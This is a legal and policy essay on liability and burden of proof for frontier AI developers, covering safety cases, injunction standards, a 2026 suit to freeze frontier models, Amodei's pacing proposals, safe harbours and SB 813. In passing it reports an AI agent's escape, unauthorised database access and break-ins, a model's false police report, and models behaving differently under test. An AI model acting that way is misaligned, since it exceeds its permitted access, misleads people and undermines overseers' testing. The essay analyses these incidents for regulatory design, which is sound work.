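A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people. The operator must identify what could cause a major accident and show how it controls the risks. The platform cannot operate until the regulator accepts the case.

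For the hospital attack, the main claim might be that an agent under test cannot reach outside computers. The developer could support this with evidence that the machines have no internet connection, that a monitor stops suspicious commands, and that a firewall blocks whatever gets past the monitor. If each safeguard fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million runs. If one engineer's mistake can disable all three, they could fail together in close to one run in 100. A good reviewer would look for such a mistake before accepting the one-in-a-million figure.

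Reviewers do not always examine a safety case closely enough. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had already assumed the Nimrod was safe.

Frontier developers already assess their models under their own safety frameworks, but they also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes this as industry practice. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks against detailed criteria and found a median of only 18%. A framework that matched the best company's score on each criterion would get 54%, so developers could improve considerably by copying one another.

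Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold in Article 51(2) to notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, the stricter rules for models with systemic risk apply.

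The argument under Article 52 suits a developer whose model used a great deal of computing power but turned out to be weak, whereas a safety case is for a developer that admits its model is powerful and argues that its precautions are good enough. Failure also has much milder consequences under Article 52, because the developer can keep selling the model under the stricter rules.

| Rule | What the company must show | Who decides | If the evidence is insufficient |
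|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval since 1962 | The drug is safe and works | FDA | No sale |
| REACH registration | Required safety data | European Chemicals Agency | No sale without a complete file; weak data may bring only a request for more |
| REACH authorisation | Adequate control, or benefits that outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative | European Commission | No use after a set date |
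| Offshore safety case | Major accident risks are under control | British regulators | No operation |
| AI Act, Article 52 | The model poses no systemic risk | European Commission | Sale continues under stricter rules |

### The suit to stop frontier development

Without a law of this kind, people who fear a catastrophe can ask a court to order developers to stop. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in state court in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press, 2026).

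The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI) and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

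The complaint opens with evidence that required no disclosure. It describes OpenAI's July escape, an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

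Bot Mutiny found no response from any defendant and no ruling by 13 November.

To sue under this law as private claimants, the groups must first show that they lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice, so the groups may meet it if they did such work for reasons other than the lawsuit.

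### How likely the harm must be

Warnings from chief executives are good evidence that a danger exists, but courts normally require more before they stop an activity. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups tried to restrict the US Navy's sonar training off California because it might injure whales. Lower courts had granted an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) partly because irreparable harm was possible. The Supreme Court held that a claimant seeking an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is *likely*, that it will probably win the case, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. The Navy won, largely because the Court gave great weight to its need for realistic training.

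Amodei's 25% estimate would not make a catastrophe likely in the ordinary sense. More break-ins by AI agents probably would count as likely, but a judge could deal with those by ordering developers to isolate their test environments. The groups have strong evidence of break-ins, but only the risk of a catastrophe would justify the order they are asking for.

A different approach would let the size of the harm make up for its low probability. In 1986 Judge Richard Posner proposed that a court grant an injunction before trial if

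*P* × *H*_c > (1 − *P*) × *H*_d,

where *P* is the probability that the claimant should win the case, *H*_c the harm to the claimant if the court wrongly refuses the order, and *H*_d the harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it. Suppose a freeze during the trial would remove a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, so that *H*_c is $10 billion, and the groups have a 40% chance of winning. The left side is $4 billion. If the freeze would cost the companies $5 billion, the right side is $3 billion and the court grants it. If it would cost them $10 billion, the right side is $6 billion and the court refuses. Under *Winter*, the groups lose either way if the trillion-dollar disaster is their only harm, because 1% is not likely.

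*Winter* governs federal courts, but the San Francisco judge would apply California's test, which weighs the chance of success against the harm to each side. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant when a public body seeks to stop a breach of a law that expressly allows injunctions and will probably win. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. The non-profit groups cannot use this presumption, but California's attorney general could if he brought a similar suit.

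In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), a federal appeals court acted on a health risk before harm was proven. An ore-processing company was dumping about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior, and fibres resembling asbestos had reached the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota. The court found it unproven that the fibres were more likely than not to make anyone ill, but found that they raised a "reasonable medical concern". This was enough under the water pollution statute, which covered discharges "endangering" health. The trial judge had ordered the plant to stop immediately, but the appeals court gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste onto land.

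The main difference from *Reserve Mining* is that the AI claimants have no statute that forbids endangering the public with a frontier model, though a legislature could enact one. The case also suggests that a judge who is worried but unsure will prefer an order that lets the business continue more safely.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which would restrict the company before those models caused any harm. The motion was still pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added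 safeguards.

Developers may also be sued for slowing down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a claim by AI users in Florida and California that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google broke competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down. A statute that required each company to wait would give developers a much better defence than a voluntary agreement does.

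### Amodei's proposals

Amodei proposed such a statute on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines five elements of a federal law for frontier developers. Each element affects who must supply evidence and what happens if it is missing, though he did not present them as rules about the burden of proof. The table applies the wording of his outline, which leaves many details open.

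| Element | Who supplies the evidence | What happens if it is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model begins | The developer | Work continues |
| Mandatory outside testing, with government power to block a model | Government or licensed testers | Work apparently continues, since the government may block only an "unacceptable risk" |
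| Embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee | The evaluators, using the developer's information | Unspecified |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps improve later ones | Nobody | The wait ends on time unless an agency extends it |
| Capability thresholds that block models without matching safety improvements | Presumably the developer | The model stays blocked |

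Only the capability thresholds clearly resemble drug approval. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer may not train or deploy it without showing that its safeguards have improved to match. The power to block models could work the same way, but a developer would argue that the government has to prove the risk is unacceptable. Congress could settle this by requiring the developer to show that the risk is acceptable.

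Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also thinks the government should be able to block models, but he expects disputes over judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, since compliance with a cap is easier to prove than safety.

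Under the waiting period, the only thing left to prove is whether a model is "significantly" more capable than its predecessors. Its weakness is that nothing has to improve while it runs. Lifland's modelling suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes partly to investor pressure. Lifland estimates the 14-day wait would gain about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible course is to stop.

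Embedded evaluators can see most of what the hospital claimants cannot, but they need power to act on it. Amodei's September essay compares them to bank supervisors. In a response, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. A developer can ignore an evaluator it invited in. The statute could solve this by treating an evaluator's unresolved objection as a reason to block the model until the developer answers it.

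Amodei is more cautious about liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he says that developers should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with the new law should not protect them from lawsuits. That is the existing negligence rule, and he proposes no presumption to help claimants prove negligence. But risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators' findings would give claimants far more evidence than they have now, provided the law let courts see it.

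*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Their prospects may improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump could veto a bill. He has dismissed calls for regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

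### Is it fair to demand proof of safety?

People who favour putting the burden on developers argue that some mistakes cannot be corrected. A developer can still release a safe model after a regulator wrongly delays it, but nobody can undo the deaths if the regulator wrongly allows a model that kills millions of people. In 1998 a group of scientists and activists set out a strong form of this precautionary principle in the Wingspread Statement, under which whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. Lifland similarly would prevent the development of superintelligent AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

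Critics reply that nobody can prove a frontier model safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find methods the testers never tried. *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists assumptions that must hold before a developer can rely on its tests, including that the testers have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.

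Even under ideal conditions, testing for rare failures takes a very large number of runs. If a model completes *n* independent runs without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that fewer than one run in a million ends in a break-in would take about 3 million clean runs, more than 20 times as many as Anthropic searched in July. The result would be weak evidence if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

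This is a good objection to a rule that demands proof of no risk, but hardly any law does. The FDA approves drugs that kill some patients because the benefits to others are larger. A legislature can likewise ask for evidence that developers are able to provide, such as evidence that a test environment has no route to the internet, or that outside experts spent a month attacking the safeguards without defeating them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of assurance levels that would specify what each kind of audit can and cannot show. A rule could require a particular level, and legislators could raise it as auditing methods improve.

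The other objection is that delay also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within ten years. Evidence from drug regulation gives this objection some support. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, although other researchers attribute part of the fall to other causes. Patients who die waiting for a drug are also harder to identify than patients killed by a bad one, so regulators may worry about them less.

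How much this matters depends on the length of the delay and the size of the disaster. Assume a new generation of AI would save a million lives a year.

| Delay | Lives lost to the delay | Cut in risk needed if the disaster would kill 10 million | Cut in risk needed if it would kill all 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | About 250,000 | 2.5 percentage points | 0.003 percentage points |
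| 10 years | 10 million | 100 percentage points | 0.125 percentage points |

A 90-day delay is easy to justify if it reduces the risk of human extinction even slightly. If the disaster would instead kill 10 million people, the delay has to reduce the risk substantially. A ten-year delay is not worth it even to prevent a disaster of that size that was otherwise certain. The precautionary argument is therefore strongest for threats to everybody, and is a poor reason to make a developer prove that its chatbot will never give bad medical advice.

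The calculation leaves out what other countries do. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, so Americans would bear the delay and might still face the disaster. Lifland accepts that a long slowdown probably requires an agreement with China, and would pause now to show that the United States is serious about one. While no such agreement exists, a rule that makes developers prove they have taken specific precautions is easier to defend, because a developer that has already taken them loses little time.

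Congress would also have to decide what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Before 1962, a new drug was approved automatically if the agency did not act in time. Frances Kelsey still kept thalidomide off the US market under that rule, but an understaffed agency may let a dangerous model through. If the model is refused automatically instead, the agency can stop it without giving a reason. For models above a threshold for catastrophic risk, a missed deadline should mean refusal, but the developer should be able to ask a court to order a prompt decision.

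## Writing the rebuttal and limiting wrong results

Once a presumption or burden shift applies, the developer can still avoid liability through rebuttal. If rebuttal is too easy, one friendly witness is enough to defeat the claim. If no developer can meet the standard for rebuttal, the rule is effectively strict liability, which can make a developer less careful about disasters it could never pay for.

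An example adapted from Ramakrishnan shows how the chance to rebut a claim can make extra safety spending worthwhile. A developer worth $5 billion can buy a basic safety programme for $10 million, which leaves a 1% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe, or an advanced one for $50 million, which leaves a 0.5% chance. If the developer always has to pay after a catastrophe, it can lose at most $5 billion. The advanced programme then saves it only $25 million (0.5% × $5 billion) for an extra $40 million, so it buys the basic one. If the advanced programme also gave it an 80% chance of rebutting the claim, its expected loss would fall from $50 million under the basic programme to $5 million. That saving of $45 million would justify the extra $40 million.

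### What should count as an answer

The developer's evidence should address the exact fact the court has presumed. It should also date from before the dispute wherever possible, because records made afterwards are easier to shape.

| Presumed fact | Evidence that should be enough | Evidence that should not be enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was the developer's | Complete connection logs with no match to the hospital's traces; another company's logs that do match | An engineer's memory that no agent was running |
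| The developer was careless | Settings recorded at the time that show a closed connection; earlier tests of the same safeguard on the same version | A written policy; a general safety certificate; tests of a later version |
| The agent caused the shutdown | Proof that something else did, such as a power failure before the agent arrived | The possibility that a human hacker did it |

An outside auditor's approval is stronger evidence of care the more often that auditor fails bad safeguards. In the earlier example, proof of a broken commitment raised the probability of fault to 67%, or odds of 2 to 1. Suppose an auditor had approved the developer's safeguards a month before the attack. If that auditor passes 95% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones, the approval lowers the probability of fault to 39%, and the developer has rebutted the presumption. If the auditor instead passes 80%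 of careless developers, the probability falls only to 63%, and the developer loses. Courts should ask auditors how many developers they have failed and why.

If the developer could have settled the question with a record that would have cost little to keep, it should have to disprove the presumed fact, not just raise doubt about it. If the question may have no answer, such as why a model attacked, the developer should be able to respond by proving what precautions it took.

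### A clause for the hospital case

A state legislature could write the rule like this:

1. The court shall presume that an AI agent was a developer's if the claimant proves that it came from a server the developer was using, and the developer cannot produce the connection logs that the law required it to keep.
2. The court shall presume that a developer was careless if its agent entered a network without permission and the claimant proves that the developer had broken a published commitment meant to prevent such entry.
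3. The developer may rebut either presumption only by proving, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the presumed fact is untrue.
4. Evidence that other companies used the server does not by itself rebut the first presumption. If that presumption applies to several developers, they shall divide the damages according to the probability that each was responsible.

Changing "untrue" to "uncertain" in the third paragraph would reverse the result in the earlier case, where two companies shared the server, the logs are gone, and the jurors cannot decide whether to believe the developer's engineer. Under the original wording, the developer has failed to prove that the agent was someone else's, so the patient wins on that point. With "uncertain", the developer only has to prove that the matter is in doubt, which it has done. The presumption no longer applies, the evidence is evenly balanced again,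 and the patient loses.

The fourth paragraph keeps three companies that shared a server from all avoiding liability by blaming one another. Dividing the damages among them means the court doesn't make each company pay in full for the same attack.

### The constitutional limit

The US Constitution restricts which facts a legislature may connect in this way, and the two railroad cases described at the start set the limit. In *Mobile, Jackson & Kansas City Railroad v. Turnipseed* (1910), the Supreme Court required "some rational connection" between the fact proved and the fact presumed, and a fair opportunity to rebut. The Court upheld Mississippi's presumption because railroad accidents often do result from carelessness and the railroad could easily answer it.

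The Court struck down Georgia's presumption in *Western & Atlantic Railroad v. Henderson* (1929) because it lacked that rational connection. The Court also objected that the presumption stayed in the case as evidence for jurors to weigh against the railroad's witnesses. Later decisions have weakened the second objection, but a legislature's presumption still needs the rational connection.

The Court applied the test generously in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), when coal companies challenged the black lung programme. One presumption was that a miner with the disease and at least ten years in the mines had developed it there. The companies complained that this ignored differences between mines. The Court answered that longer exposure makes the disease more likely, and that Congress could choose the number of years. It also upheld a presumption, which companies could not rebut, that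 miners with the most advanced form of the disease were totally disabled. It reasoned that Congress could have awarded benefits to everyone with that condition.

The model clause should pass. An agent from a developer's server is more likely to belong to that developer than an agent from elsewhere, and a developer's broken promise about network access is evidence that it was careless about that access. A presumption that every developer above a computing threshold is careless would be much more like Georgia's. A legislature that wants all of them to pay for catastrophic harm should enact strict liability openly, since *Usery* suggests that it has more freedom to choose who bears a loss than to declare a doubtful fact true.

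*Usery* also upheld liability to miners who had left the industry before the law existed, as a rational way to spread the cost of their illness. A new AI statute might therefore apply to earlier attacks, though a developer could fairly complain if it had to produce logs that no law required it to keep at the time.

### Examining secret evidence

The developer's best evidence may include trade secrets, unpatched security flaws or instructions for making a virus. If the developer cannot present this evidence safely, it may lose a case it should win. The new European product liability directive already lets courts redact documents and restrict attendance at hearings. American courts have four main tools for protecting such evidence.

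The first is a protective order, under which a judge limits who may read the files and what they may do with them. For software, the order can limit access to outside lawyers and approved experts, who must use an offline computer in a locked room. It still relies on those people to be careful. In Apple's patent fight with Samsung, Samsung's outside lawyers did not fully redact an expert report, and Samsung employees gained access to confidential terms of Apple's licences. An order in an AI case should never let anyone take a copy of the weights. A protective order also doesn't show that the files are complete. The hospital's expert can inspect only what the developer put on the computer, so a hash lodged with an outside custodian is still necessary.

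A closed hearing keeps the public out while witnesses discuss the dangerous parts. California judges must first find an overriding interest in secrecy that nothing less restrictive would protect. Closing the hearing prevents outsiders from checking whether the verdict followed from the evidence, and other victims may never hear of the flaw. The jurors, whom nobody has vetted, still hear everything. In a virus case, the expert could instead testify that the model supplied a missing step that public sources did not, without describing the step. California's SB 813, a 2026 law on AI auditors reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires an auditor that redacts its annual report to describe what it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. Courts could demand the same of a developer that redacts its documents.

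Judges can also appoint their own experts, whom both sides may question. In 1996 a federal judge appointed four scientists to assess whether silicone breast implants caused disease throughout the body. After about two years, the scientists found no good evidence that the implants did. Independent experts on frontier models may be harder to find. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the organisations that test models were founded and are staffed by former employees of the leading developers, who may still own shares in those companies and who need the companies' permission to keep testing. A court should require candidates to disclose such ties. Even an honest expert can make a mistake, which neither side can easily find if nobody else may repeat the tests.

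Supervised access lets the claimant's expert run agreed tests on the developer's own machines. This is the best way to learn what a model does, but it doesn't show whether the model and its safeguards are the same as they were on the day of the attack. The developer should have to show that they match a hash recorded at the time. A neutral supervisor should watch the tests, because otherwise the developer would learn the claimant's strategy from the questions.

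In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law with similar terms for outside evaluators, and those terms would also suit a court's expert. The evaluators would see unredacted risk reports and question the company, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). They could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, but would otherwise be mostly free to publish their concerns.

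### Presumptions that favour developers

A legislature can also write a presumption in the developer's favour, often called a safe harbour. It gives developers that meet certain conditions some protection from liability.

Drug law shows how strong a presumption in a defendant's favor can become. Under a 2003 Texas law, courts presume that a drug company is not liable for failing to warn if the drug carried FDA-approved warnings. A patient can rebut this on only a few grounds, including that the company withheld important information from the FDA. In *Lofton v. McNeil* (2012), a federal appeals court held that federal law blocks that argument unless the FDA has found fraud. The FDA seldom makes such a finding, so the presumption is close to immunity.

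Michigan went further with a 1995 law, repealed in 2023, that barred nearly all product liability claims over FDA-approved drugs unless the company had misled the agency. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether patients could use this exception, and the Supreme Court split 4–4 in 2008. A safe harbour for AI developers should therefore let the court itself decide whether the developer misled its regulator or auditor. If the regulator is federal, Congress would have to give courts that power.

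The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the state's AI Act, used a milder version. It required developers of AI systems for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care against discrimination. A developer that complied with specified provisions was presumed to have done so. Only the state attorney general could enforce the final Act, so the presumption helped developers only in cases brought by that office.

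Nobody ever used the presumption, because Colorado postponed the Act to June 2026 and then replaced it in May, after industry opposition and a lawsuit by xAI. The new law replaces the duty of care with notices, explanations and human review (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although in May xAI was planning to challenge it as well. The Colorado General Assembly also provided that complying with the new law is no defence under any other law.

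### From immunity to evidence in California

SB 813 originally gave developers much stronger protection. A developer could defeat an injury claim by showing that a private body had certified its model, unless the developer's misconduct was intentional. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of those bodies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned of a "check-the-box" approach to safety, in which developers would do the minimum and certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards.

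The committee's amendments turned the defence into a rebuttable presumption of due care, which the claimant could overcome with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. That would have changed very little, because a patient who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. A presumption of care matters only if it requires stronger proof or limits what the patient may argue, as the Texas law does.

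Later versions removed the presumption, as successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The Act, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, treats an audit done to a standard identified under it as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. Audits remain voluntary, and the state has until January 2028 to set criteria for recognising auditors. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the voluntary approach but called a separate California scheme premature.

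This seems the best of the three versions. Jurors can give a strict audit more weight than a lenient one, whereas the original defence would have treated them alike. Consumer lawyers who opposed the first bill similarly argued that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards.

### When a safe harbour makes models safer

Whether a safe harbour improves safety depends on what the developer would have done without it. Suppose there is a 4% yearly chance of a break-in that would cost $400 million. A certified checklist costs $1 million and cuts the chance to 3%. A further precaution, which the checklist omits, costs $2 million and cuts the chance to 2%. Certification gives complete protection from liability.

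| How often victims win | Expected harm without the safe harbour | Expected harm with it |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $8 million | $12 million |
| 10% of the time | $16 million | $12 million |

If victims always win, the developer would take both precautions without a safe harbour, and the safe harbour gives it a reason to do only what the checklist requires. If they win only 10% of the time, it would take neither, because each would cut its expected liability by just $400,000. Under the safe harbour, it pays $1 million for the checklist to escape $1.6 million of expected liability. Safe harbours therefore help most where victims are unlikely to win. If the checklist only required a developer to write a policy, the developer would gain the same protection while the chance of harm stayed at 4%.

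The case for a complete safe harbour weakens as presumptions and burden shifts improve lawsuits. A legislature that still wants one should limit it to the risk and model version the auditor tested. It should also, as SB 813 does, stop auditors' fees from depending on the result.

### Less testing

Bad test results help claimants prove that a developer knew of a danger and can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability of any kind gives developers some reason not to look for risks or disclose them. Strict liability partly worsens this problem, because evidence that a model caused harm becomes more expensive for the company that finds it.

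Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. A court may admit the improvement for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the defendant disputes this. Without the rule, a developer might leave a network connection open to avoid appearing to admit fault. But many federal courts apply Rule 407 only to the repair and still admit the investigation that led to it. A statute could extend the protection to tests that a developer runs after an attack. It should not protect earlier tests, because they can show that the developer ignored a known danger, which is one of the clearest forms of carelessness.

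To encourage developers to test before an attack, a court could presume that a test the developer skipped would have revealed the danger. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of a bad result that would add $10 million to the developer's expected liability. Leaving aside the value of fixing the flaw, testing costs the developer $4 million on average. The developer will test if the presumption adds more than $4 million to its expected liability for not testing. The statute would have to name the tests, perhaps by reference to those a regulator requires, because otherwise a claimant could always think of another test the developer should have run.

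Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that injure someone and either do not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident or do not employ independent evaluators. Another proposal would penalise a developer after a catastrophe if a comparable company used a precaution that might have prevented it. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would fully solve the problem, and partly for this reason wants the law to require testing directly.

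Developers may also avoid creating evidence by releasing a model's weights, since they cannot log what downloaded copies do. A rule that penalizes missing logs makes releasing the weights more attractive. Courts should therefore consider the decision to release them when judging whether the developer took reasonable care.

### Weak claims, small companies and contracts

Burden shifting puts pressure on developers to settle weak claims. A short preliminary hearing could reduce that pressure. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of winning $2 million and the developer would spend $300,000 on its defence. The developer would rationally pay up to $400,000 to settle. Now suppose the court first holds a hearing on whether the patient can prove the trigger, which costs the developer $40,000 and ends 80% of weak claims, none of which would have won. The developer's average defence cost falls to $100,000,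 and the most it would pay to settle falls to $200,000.

A small company that did nothing wrong might still be unable to afford a $300,000 rebuttal. A legislature could apply the presumptions only to developers above California's $500 million revenue threshold, counting affiliates' revenue so that a large company cannot avoid the presumptions by moving its risky tests into a small subsidiary. Small firms that adapt someone else's model need records that belong to the original developer, so the statute should require that developer to supply them.

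Developers can also use contracts to shift the cost of liability to customers. The injured patient can still sue, having never signed the contract, but the contract can make the customer repay whatever the developer has to pay. That gives the developer less reason to fix the model, which the customer cannot do. Colorado's new law voids clauses that protect a developer or its customer from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination, but still lets both buy insurance. A law on AI agents could apply the same rule to physical injury and break-ins.

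### Ball's case for contracts

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer and former White House adviser, would give contracts a much larger role. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that software has driven American growth partly because its makers have rarely faced tort claims, and that broad liability could end this. He thinks companies and their customers can usually divide foreseeable risks better than courts can.

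Ball imagines AI systems negotiating a separate contract for each commercial use. A developer might promise to cover millions of dollars of a florist's losses but accept much less of a hospital's risk. The contracts could also include terms for people outside the deal, and the law could set minimum terms. In return, developers would be immune from tort claims. Ball expects this arrangement to compensate business customers more reliably than lawsuits, which he compares to a casino.

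A reader replied on Hyperdimensional that the hard question is what a careless developer owes an injured stranger with whom it has no contract. The hospital patient is in that position. Minimum terms could require a fund for strangers, but somebody would still have to decide, as courts do now, whose agent caused the injury and how much to pay.

A comment on Hyperdimensional, apparently by Ball, raises another objection to tort law: judges and juries are poorly suited to increasingly technical decisions. Ramakrishnan answers that courts judge human mistakes without understanding the brain, and can judge an AI developer by its policies, its release decisions and its model's accident rate. This answer is convincing for a dispute about an open network connection, but less so for one about whether a training method made a model reckless.

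Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, takes nearly the opposite position for physical injuries. He would make manufacturers and the businesses that use AI pay for all such injuries without proof of fault, partly because consumers misjudge the risks. If they do, they are also poorly placed to agree to sensible contracts.

Ball does not propose contracts as a remedy for catastrophes. He believes liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses, and he suggests technical standards or a collective insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's. His argument for contracts is therefore strongest when the loss is financial and the developer's customer is a business that can read the contract and refuse it.
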